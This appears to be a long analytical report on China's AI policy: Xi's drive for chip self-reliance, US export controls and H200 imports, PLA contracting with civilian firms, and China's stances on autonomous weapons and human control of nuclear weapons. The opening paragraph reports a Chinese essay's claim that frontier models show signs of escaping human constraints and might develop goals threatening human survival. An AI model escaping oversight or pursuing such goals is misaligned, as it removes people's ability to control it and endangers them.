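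Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, but gives no example. The author adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. On either reading, Qing Yuan warns that AI might threaten human survival.

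The essay covers military use in a single sentence. Qing Yuan writes that countries are deploying autonomous unmanned weapons faster and that intelligent command systems leave less time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly make a conflict worse. Qing Yuan adds that international law is poorly suited to restraining autonomous weapons and has no clear rules on who is guilty of war crimes involving them. Qi Haotian and other Chinese scholars had made similar points, but Xi did not make them in either of his July speeches. The essay does not name the countries deploying these weapons or mention the PLA's own orders to develop unmanned forces. Qing Yuan then calls the escape of frontier models "even more alarming" than the military danger.

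According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk (danger to humanity's survival) to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan's judgment concerns the wording and where it was published, not whether Chinese policy has changed. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view.

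On 27 November Qiushi's website published an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, which repeats the sentences on weapons and human survival but leaves out the essay's proposals, so it is unlikely that the editors had let the wording through by accident. The same language from Xi, or government restrictions on developing the models that Qing Yuan describes, would be better evidence of a change in policy. In his Shanghai and Washington speeches, Xi had not gone beyond "loss of control".

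Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the warning. The author wants emergency plans, help for developing countries and better tools for detecting risks, but does not ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan also repeats Xi's sentence about human control almost word for word and recommends long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons. The author blames "individual countries" for damaging trust with export controls and exclusive clubs, and says this has made it harder for the major powers to cooperate on military AI. Qing Yuan therefore advises governments to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and leave the harder ones until they trust each other more.

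## Why does Xi want China to make its own core AI technology?

Xi wants China to make its own advanced chips and basic software mainly because foreign governments can cut off supplies, as the United States has done several times since 2018. He also expects AI to make the economy more productive. Self-reliance would help the PLA too, particularly in a war, but neither of the two Politburo readouts on AI mentions the armed forces. By late 2026 Huawei and other Chinese designers were taking over the home market for AI chips, but China still lacked the best manufacturing machines and the fastest memory. Beijing was also restricting purchases of American chips that Chinese AI companies wanted.

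### The layers of an AI industry

A chatbot or a program that recognises ships in satellite photographs depends on several layers of technology. Engineers design a processor that can do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and a factory makes it with machines that very few companies can build. Programmers then use a framework, a set of ready-made software tools, to train a model on many of these processors. A country that lacks one layer can buy it abroad, as long as the seller's government allows the sale.

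China was already strong in chip design in 2018. According to CNAS, Huawei's Kirin 980 and an Apple chip were the only two smartphone processors in the world with 7-nanometre technology. (The number refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) But China had no major designer of advanced GPUs, the processors most often used for AI. In a lecture to legislators, Tan Tieniu cited a ranking of more than 100 AI chip companies in which no Chinese firm made the top ten (*Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, 2018).

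Eight years later, Huawei's Ascend processors lead the Chinese market. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives a projection that they will make up about 60% of sales by the end of 2026. It also cites estimates that the Ascend 910C runs language models at 60–70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and has about a seventh of the raw speed of the newer B300 on one type of calculation. These are rough figures from a trade news site, but they fit a Reuters report that Chinese chips have yet to match some capabilities of Nvidia's H200 (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). The H200 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip.

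Manufacturing was much weaker. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, only began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, five years after Intel and Samsung. Huawei therefore had the Kirin 980 made in Taiwan by TSMC, until American rules ended that arrangement in 2020. In 2023 SMIC surprised many people in Washington by making a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone, about five years after TSMC had reached that stage. The Ascend 910C is also a 7-nanometre chip. In late 2025 TSMC began producing 2-nanometre chips, which are three generations more advanced.

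SMIC's main obstacle is its lack of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints patterns with light of a very short wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the equipment. SMIC ordered one of these machines in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. SMIC has had to print the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for making working chips with it was 2028.

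AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese memory makers had a record year in 2026, but none was making this type in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own high-bandwidth memory without naming the source. In September the Russian technology site CNews reported that Chinese firms had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% within two months because foreign memory had become so expensive.

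In 2018, none of the most popular AI software frameworks came from China. The Chinese company SenseTime had 30–40% of its research team working on its own framework, Parrots, and on its computing infrastructure. But Gregory Allen of CNAS met no Chinese computer scientists from outside the company who had heard of Parrots.

Frameworks are a smaller weakness than they seem. The most popular one, PyTorch, began at Facebook, but it is open source, so anyone with a copy can keep using and changing it. China is more vulnerable through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. Engineers have spent years adapting their code to CUDA and must rewrite and retest much of it when they switch to another company's processors. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). That goal implies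 that the chips could not yet do so.

China's greatest progress has been in models. In 2018 Tan said that China was still following other countries in theoretical work, and counted 248 high-quality Chinese papers at the frontier of AI against 1,325 American ones. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model called V3, followed a month later by R1, which reasons step by step. R1 performed about as well as a leading OpenAI model on several tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors doubted that AI would need so many of its processors. By late 2026 the best freely downloadable models were Chinese, though still some months behind the best American models.

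DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that the American company Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried, with official encouragement, to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but had gone back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems.

### ZTE and Tan Tieniu's lecture

On 16 April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies for seven years from selling parts or software to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. ZTE had violated American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, then misled the department about punishing the employees involved. Its products depended on American chips, and less than a month after the ban it announced that its main operations had stopped. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after President Trump intervened and ZTE agreed to pay a $1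 billion fine and replace its board.

Xi had worried about this kind of dependence for years. In April 2016 he called foreign control of core technologies China's biggest hidden danger. The government set up a fund for the chip industry in 2014, which invested 138.7 billion yuan (about $20.5 billion), and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed to reduce reliance on imports. But many Chinese companies kept buying American chips, because they were better and the supply seemed safe. The ban on ZTE showed executives and officials how quickly an American decision could bring down a large company. Six weeks after it began, Xi told the country's leading scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging.

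Tan, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, drew the same lesson in a lecture to legislators that autumn. CNAS dates the lecture to November, but CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a short Indian news summary, puts it on 26 October, five days before Xi's first study session on AI. The earlier date is probably right. The confusion may have arisen because the English translation came out in late November and the legislature's leaders held a separate session on AI on 24 November.

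Tan called the ZTE ban a "disaster" and said China should learn from it about importing electronic components, high-end chips and basic software. He said American companies were ahead in AI chips, servers, operating systems and cloud services. He feared China's AI industry would become "hollow", with successful applications that depended on other countries' technology. He wanted an "independent and controllable" innovation system that included energy-efficient AI chips, machine learning platforms and more basic research.

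Tan's plan included the military. He praised the United States for combining civilian and military research, and asked for a Chinese system that would bring together "military, government, industry, academia, research, and applications." He also said the major military powers were competing to develop intelligentized weapons.

Tan did not want the state to fund anything called AI. He complained that local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into the field after AlphaGo's victory, and warned of a bubble. He also placed people who feared that AI could trigger a third world war in a "devil camp" and optimists in an "angel camp".

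### The study sessions of October 2018 and April 2025

The Politburo has held two study sessions devoted to AI. The readouts are DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) and Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

| | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology | Keep it "firmly grasped in our own hands" | Master high-end chips and basic software, and build an independent and controllable system |
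| Risks | Analyse and prevent "potential risks", and study legal and ethical questions | "Unprecedented risks and challenges", which call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Policy tools | Planning, training and unspecified "policy support" | Government purchasing, taxes and spending, intellectual property, finance, shared facilities and education |
| Other countries | Gain the initiative in global competition | Cooperate, help poorer countries and agree on rules soon |
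| Defence | No mention, though "national security" appears once | No mention |

In his published remarks from 2018, six months after the ZTE ban, Xi talked about China's "shortcomings" in general without naming any components. He encouraged scientists to enter a "no man's land" ahead of the existing frontier. By 2025 he was naming chips and basic software. He also called for the new whole-nation system, China's state-led approach to developing technology.

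Government purchasing may be the most important of the new policy tools. A new chipmaker has trouble finding customers while its products are worse than Nvidia's, and without customers it cannot pay for a better chip or find the faults in the current one. State buyers can provide that early business by accepting an inferior product for a few years. The usual risk of such policies is that they can also keep a bad company in business.

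Xi's language on risk became stronger too. The 2018 warning was a short passage in a paragraph mostly about schools, hospitals, housing and public services. In 2025 the risks had their own paragraph, which listed the systems China should build to deal with them. DigiChina asked specialists afterwards which parts of the message were new.

Both readouts are overwhelmingly about the economy, but the leadership may still have seen military uses for AI. The readouts are edited summaries, and Xi normally gives orders to the armed forces on other occasions. In its plan of July 2017, published in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council set a goal for China's core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and told officials to bring AI quickly into "national defense innovation".

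Officials quickly treated the 2018 speech as an instruction. At a session that November, the legislature's leaders said the speech had "set the direction" and told their committees to start research on AI law, according to Xinhua's *Senior legislators discuss legislative work to foster, regulate AI development* (2018). They also wanted "leapfrog development" in AI.

### American controls and Chinese refusals

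In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, without a licence. The Commerce Department justified this by saying that China used such chips to develop weapons and support military command decisions. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Many people in Beijing concluded that Washington wanted to hold back China's whole economy.

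Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H800. The United States banned those too in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. When Xi named chips at the April 2025 session, the Trump administration had just restricted the H20, another weakened chip. The administration reversed that decision three months later.

By then some of the resistance came from Beijing. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip that might let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied there were any. That October the Party's Central Committee, in its recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, basic software and several other fields.

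Nvidia's H200 chip gave Beijing a clearer choice. Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the United States began licensing exports case by case in January. Reuters reported in May that ten Chinese firms had approval. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

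Around that time Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. Officials preferred companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model), which makes sense because training is harder to move to new hardware.

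Moon (2026), citing the Financial Times in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, reported that the two companies received 10,000 H200 chips each in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the American licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On the mainland's unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

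### How civilian technology reaches the PLA

Chinese leaders have tried since 1978 to connect the arms industry with the civilian economy. Deng Xiaoping wanted arms factories to make civilian goods as well. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi made central to defence policy, was also meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces. The PLA can commission a civilian company or university to build something, or pay for research at universities that also work on civilian projects. It can also download a model that a company has published. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model and could carry out support tasks by itself. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so this did not require the company's cooperation.

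The best public evidence on contracts comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025). They used keywords and language models to find 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts cover drones, language and vision models, logistics, data processing and much else.

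A total of 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and divided them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

| Suppliers with two or more contracts | Total value, where published | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
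| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system. The company has close ties to iFlytek, which is known for civilian speech recognition. Civilian companies do many of the PLA's smaller AI projects, but the nontraditional vendors received only about a quarter of the published contract value, while the state-owned companies of the old arms industry received over 60%.

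The study probably misses the most important work because it does not include secret contracts. The contracts with a published value total $535.5 million, a tiny part of China's military budget. Some vendors may have undisclosed state owners. Notices rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, but the researchers could not say whether military-civil fusion was the cause.

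Universities also won some of the contracts. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, won 33. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won 14, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Shanghai Jiao Tong's projects included tracking fast-moving targets and helping to design underwater drones.

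Northwestern Polytechnical also shows how American chips reach such places. The United States has had the university on an export blacklist since 2001. In October 2026 its management school bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). In January its cybersecurity school had awarded two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, for adapting and training models. The records do not link these chips to weapons research and contain little information about where they came from. There are far too few chips here to train a leading model, but eight may be enough to adapt a modest system to a particular kind of data, which is all that many military tasks need.

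These purchases also suggest that Chinese processors were not yet a full replacement, even for institutions close to the armed forces. PLA authors had complained for years about the shortage of advanced chips.

### Economic security, war or retaliation?

One explanation is that Xi wants a rich economy that other countries cannot coerce. Nearly everything in the two readouts supports this, as do the industrial plans that came before the American controls. But refusing the H200 hurts the economy in the short term, because companies that could use it to train better models have to wait or pay triple. Beijing must think that the benefit of a protected market for Huawei and others will eventually outweigh this harm.

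Another explanation is that Xi is preparing for a war. A conflict over Taiwan would probably stop supplies from TSMC and lead to severe Western sanctions, so a country that expected such a conflict would want to make its own chips first. In May 2023 Xi told the Party's National Security Commission to prepare for "worst-case" and "extreme" scenarios. Tan's lecture and the 2017 plan both connect AI with defence.

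But the PLA's needs alone can hardly explain an effort of this size. Most missiles and drones use older chips that China can already make. The most advanced chips matter more for training models and running large simulations, and the PLA could have secured enough for that by quietly stockpiling Nvidia chips. Preparing for wartime sanctions is a better military reason than equipping the forces, because sanctions would hit factories, banks and power grids as well as weapons.

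The remaining explanation is that China is reacting to foreign controls. This fits the timing well, because Xi's language became more specific as the restrictions grew. It cannot explain why the chip fund began in 2014 or why Xi was worried in 2016, although the United States did restrict chip sales to Chinese supercomputing centres in 2015. It can still fit China's decision in 2026 to limit purchases even after Washington relaxed the rules. Washington had banned and unbanned the H20 within three months in 2025, so Chinese officials had good reason to think that a supply of H200s might not last.

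Economic security is the best single explanation, and the controls explain much of the urgency. The military motive is real but harder to measure, and it overlaps with the economic one. Allen described this overlap in 2019, writing that commercial success in chips would both reduce American leverage over China and give the Chinese military more useful technology.

### Did the controls speed up self-reliance or slow down Chinese AI?

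People who think the controls backfired can point to Nvidia's sales in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) cites analysts who expected Chinese companies to take almost all of the market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and the push for self-reliance. The Chinese designer Biren had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 2,000% more than a year earlier. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to put up with a slower, unfamiliar chip. Now their purchases pay for the next design, and their engineers help fix the software.

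The evidence has some weaknesses. Huang wanted Washington to let Nvidia sell more, so he had an interest in saying the controls had failed. Biren's growth looks large because it started from very little. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card in 2026, at a total list price of over $35 billion, which suggests they were still interested in American products. Beijing's own import policy also created some of the demand for Chinese chips.

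Statements and spending by Chinese companies give some evidence that the controls slowed Chinese AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. Two years later, companies were paying three times the old price for H200 servers, and officials allowed some imports because of a shortage of computing power for training. Without the controls, Chinese firms could have bought far more computing power and run more experiments.

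However, Chinese models remained only months behind the American leaders after four years of restrictions. Some of that success came from ingenuity. DeepSeek's engineers worked out how to train V3 efficiently on weakened chips, and might have tried less hard with better ones. Chinese companies also bought chips before each ban, rented them abroad and obtained others through intermediaries. Better enforcement by Washington might have made the controls more effective, but it might also have pushed Beijing to act sooner.

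The controls almost certainly raised the market share of Chinese chips by removing their main competitor, but probably lowered their quality, because SMIC could not buy the best machines. If ASML had delivered the machine SMIC ordered in 2018, Huawei's processors would probably be faster today, but fewer Chinese companies would have had a reason to buy them.

The controls may matter less to the PLA than to DeepSeek. PLA researchers can use published models and rent a few servers, and most of the PLA's AI suppliers are not under American sanctions. McFaul said in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that the range of technologies in the contracts showed that America had limited ability to constrain China's military modernisation. The controls could still hold back military projects that need thousands of chips, such as training a large model on secret data, but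 outsiders do not know how many such projects the PLA has.

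## What limits on military AI has China proposed or accepted?

China has called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, published principles for military AI and agreed with the United States that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But none of the limits it has accepted so far is legally binding, and other countries could check very few of them. A treaty would be binding, but China has defined these weapons so narrowly that its ban would probably cover nothing the PLA wants.

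Much of the record comes from Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

### The five features of 2018

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons "to fill the legal gap", according to Lawfare, an American website on national security law. China's next paper, in April 2018, left that proposal out and asked only for full consideration of how existing law applies. The paper also listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon.

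Suppose an army has a missile-armed drone. The crew gives it a search area and a description of enemy air-defence vehicles. The drone then finds a vehicle, selects it as a target and fires without human approval, but the crew can recall it at any time before it fires. The table compares China's list with this drone and with a version that has no radio link.

| Feature in the 2018 paper | Drone that the crew can recall | Same drone with no radio link |
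|---|---|---|
| Lethality: enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Probably not | Arguably, after launch |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it is activated | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, setting or target | No, it looks for one kind of vehicle | No |
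| Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect | No, if its software is fixed before launch | No |

The recallable drone clearly has only the first of the five features. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3* recorded at the time that China wanted any definition to include all five, so the ability to recall the drone would be enough to exempt it. Yet most people who worry about "killer robots" have this kind of weapon in mind, because a machine decides whom to attack.

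Autonomy is the hardest feature to apply. An online essay, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes the Chinese paper as requiring the absence of human control "during the entire process of executing a task". A lawyer could argue that a crew that never orders a drone's recall isn't controlling it. But people chose the search area and launched the drone, and if those steps are part of the task, hardly any weapon could meet the requirement.

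Without a radio link, the drone would have at most three of the five features. A machine with all five would attack anyone in any circumstances, be impossible to stop, and teach itself things its makers did not expect. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and a commander would have nearly as much reason to fear this machine as the enemy would. China could ratify a ban on it without cancelling any weapon it is known to be developing.

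### A ban on use only

On 13 April 2018, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation told the meeting it wanted to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons after all. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental groups, added China to its list of countries calling for a ban. The list grew from 22 to 26 countries that week.

China's place on that list can be misleading, because its delegation said its ban was "limited to use only". CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018, another version of the Lawfare article) notes that, on the same day, the Chinese air force announced details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements are compatible, since a ban on use would still allow an army to develop, test and stockpile such swarms.

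A ban on use would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors would have no forbidden factories or stockpiles to look for, so a violation would become apparent only in a war. Even then, investigators would have to prove that no human could have intervened, and the best evidence would be in the attacker's own computer logs.

China has offered the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development. Norinco was marketing such a laser, the ZM-87, when negotiators adopted the protocol, and China still joined. So a ban on use can constrain a country if it covers a weapon already being sold, and China has accepted such a constraint before. The five features of 2018 do not describe any weapon known to be on the market.

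### "Acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* returned to the five features in August 2022. It calls weapons that have all five "unacceptable" and says countries could prohibit them by treaty. "Acceptable" weapons may have a high degree of autonomy, but people must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. Their use must also follow the main rules on protecting civilians, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

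Many weapons would fit into neither group, including the original Harpy, an Israeli drone. Its crew cannot call it back, so it is not "acceptable". But it attacks only radars and does not teach itself new abilities, so it isn't "unacceptable" either. This gap matters in practice because China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s.

The paper supports a narrow definition, arguing that much of the technology also has civilian uses and that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences. It also says a wider discussion would bring more disagreement and make any result less likely. China also wants negotiators to separate autonomous weapons from remote-controlled and automatic ones, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people.

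China's proposal is partly reasonable. A warship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles protects its crew and rarely endangers civilians, so a treaty that banned it would lose the support of most navies. But negotiators could exempt such guns without limiting the ban to weapons that are indiscriminate, unstoppable and self-evolving all at once. Like China, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Its 2021 proposal would ban weapons designed to attack people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, so unlike China's, it would cover weapons that armies might want.

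China is less consistent about reconnaissance. It argues that autonomy outside the "killing chain" raises no humanitarian concern, and gives intelligence-gathering drones as an example. Two paragraphs later, it lists observation as the first link in that chain. If software on a surveillance drone misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher and passes the location to an artillery battery, the error can kill people even though the drone is unarmed. Many of the decision aids that PLA writers admire would raise the same problem.

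The paper's most demanding requirement is that humans be able to suspend a weapon at any time. Some Chinese experts want drones to carry on when jamming cuts their radio links, but nobody could suspend a drone in that situation. To comply, the PLA would have to make its drones stop attacking whenever they lost contact, which would significantly limit the drones' usefulness in a war over Taiwan, where both sides would jam heavily.

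China did not offer to let anyone enforce this requirement. It wanted each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation". It also recommended training for operators, "self-restraint" in research and exchanges of case studies. These steps would be useful, but the PLA could change or ignore them without breaking a promise to another country.

### Principles for all military AI

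The 2022 paper built on a broader statement that China submitted to the convention's review conference in December 2021. CGTN's *China submits position paper on regulating military application of AI* (2021) presented it as a first for China. In that statement, China asked countries, especially the major powers, to use military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. China also wanted people to remain responsible for what weapons do.

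The wider scope is an improvement, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover software that advises a general or picks targets for a human pilot. But the principles do not bind China, and the limit on "absolute" advantage leaves it a lot of room. A country that thinks it is behind the United States can justify building almost anything as catching up.

In a paper for the convention's November 2025 meeting, China (2025) repeated that military AI should help maintain peace, comply with international law and keep collateral casualties to a minimum. The laws of war already require commanders to take precautions to minimise civilian casualties, so the last two points mostly restate existing duties.

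### Summits and UN votes

Since 2023 governments have also met at summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started outside the United Nations. Each summit produced a legally non-binding text that countries could endorse.

| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
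| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China endorsed only the most general of the three texts, the Hague call, which mainly urged countries to use military AI responsibly and keep discussing it. The Seoul blueprint went into more detail on human involvement, testing and legal reviews of weapons. The A Coruña document included clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. Only 35 of the 85 countries at that summit endorsed it.

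China's record at the three summits suggests that it signs vague texts and refuses specific ones, but three summits are too few to be sure. China also prefers to negotiate at the UN, where it has more influence over the drafting than at a meeting organised by American allies, and this may have contributed to its refusals. That preference cannot be the whole explanation, because China signed the text in The Hague, and that summit was outside the UN too.

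China has also departed from the majority in some UN votes. In December 2023 it abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which 152 countries supported. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. China abstained again in December 2025, on a resolution that urged the experts in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement so that negotiations could follow. The United States and Russia voted against the 2025 resolution.

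Abstaining lets China withhold support from a resolution without joining the small group of countries that vote against it. The resolutions would not have bound China even if it had voted for them. China sponsored its own General Assembly resolution on AI, adopted in July 2024, but limited it to non-military uses.

### Fu Cong at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, spoke at an open Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Xinhua reports that Fu asked all countries to be prudent and responsible with military AI and to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. He opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians. He also wanted humans to always keep "the final power of decision" (最终决策权).

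This phrase could be stricter than the 2022 paper. The recallable drone meets that paper's standard because its crew can suspend it. It is much harder to say that the crew has the final decision if the drone picks a vehicle and fires before anyone has looked at the picture. But Fu did not say which decisions he meant, so a Chinese official could reply that a human made the final decision by launching the drone.

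The PLA's Chinese-language news website republished Xinhua's report the next day, so its military readers could see the principle. Because Fu speaks only for the foreign ministry, the report was not an order to them.

Much of the speech was about other subjects, and Xinhua's summary had one sentence on military AI. Fu defended each country's right to choose its own AI suppliers and criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology, a familiar complaint about the United States and its allies. He also warned about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, and invited countries to join the new AI organisation in Shanghai.

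### The agreement to draft rules

Two months later, on 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

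China could have blocked the decision under the convention's consensus rule, and it evidently did not. Allowing the decision is weaker than supporting a binding treaty, although China has said since 2016 that it wants one, except in its April 2018 paper, which did not address the question. China also gave up little by letting the drafting start, because it can still argue over every sentence and refuse to join any agreement that results.

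The main test of China's position will probably be which definition of an autonomous weapon it accepts. Since 2024 the experts have been discussing a draft that describes one as a weapon that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. The recallable drone would almost certainly fit, because nobody intervenes when it chooses a target and fires. If China accepts something close to this draft, the rules could affect weapons the PLA may want. If it insists on the five features, the experts will have to choose between a ban that covers almost no weapons and no consensus.

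### Geneva, May 2024

Official talks with Washington have a much shorter history. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, and White House and State Department officials led the American side.

The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. Neither government accepted any limits, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

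### Human control over nuclear weapons

China's most specific commitment on military AI came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. They affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include the point about nuclear weapons, so there is little dispute that Xi accepted it.

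The statement is a political promise that neither legislature ratified. It provides for no inspectors and sets no penalty for a breach. An outsider could not confirm that China or the United States is keeping the promise without access to some of that country's most secret computers and procedures.

China probably gave up very little by promising not to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The top leadership has always kept tight control of them, and a Party that worries about whether its generals will obey has good reason not to hand the decision to a machine. Still, China made the promise two years after the Western nuclear powers did. It may have been reluctant to talk about its nuclear forces, or it may have been saving the concession for a summit. Either would explain the delay, so the delay is not good evidence that China was planning to automate a launch.

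The promise covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. The Pentagon has reported that China is developing the ability to launch some missiles on warning, before an enemy's missiles arrive. A leader in that situation might have only minutes to decide and would depend heavily on computer output. China could keep its promise even if its leader were, in practice, approving a computer's conclusion.

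Despite these gaps, the statement is more useful than most of China's UN papers because it covers a particular decision and kind of weapon, with no exceptions. If China announced an automatic launch system, it would clearly be breaking its word. Few of the other texts are specific enough to make a violation that obvious.

### The dialogue and channel of September 2026

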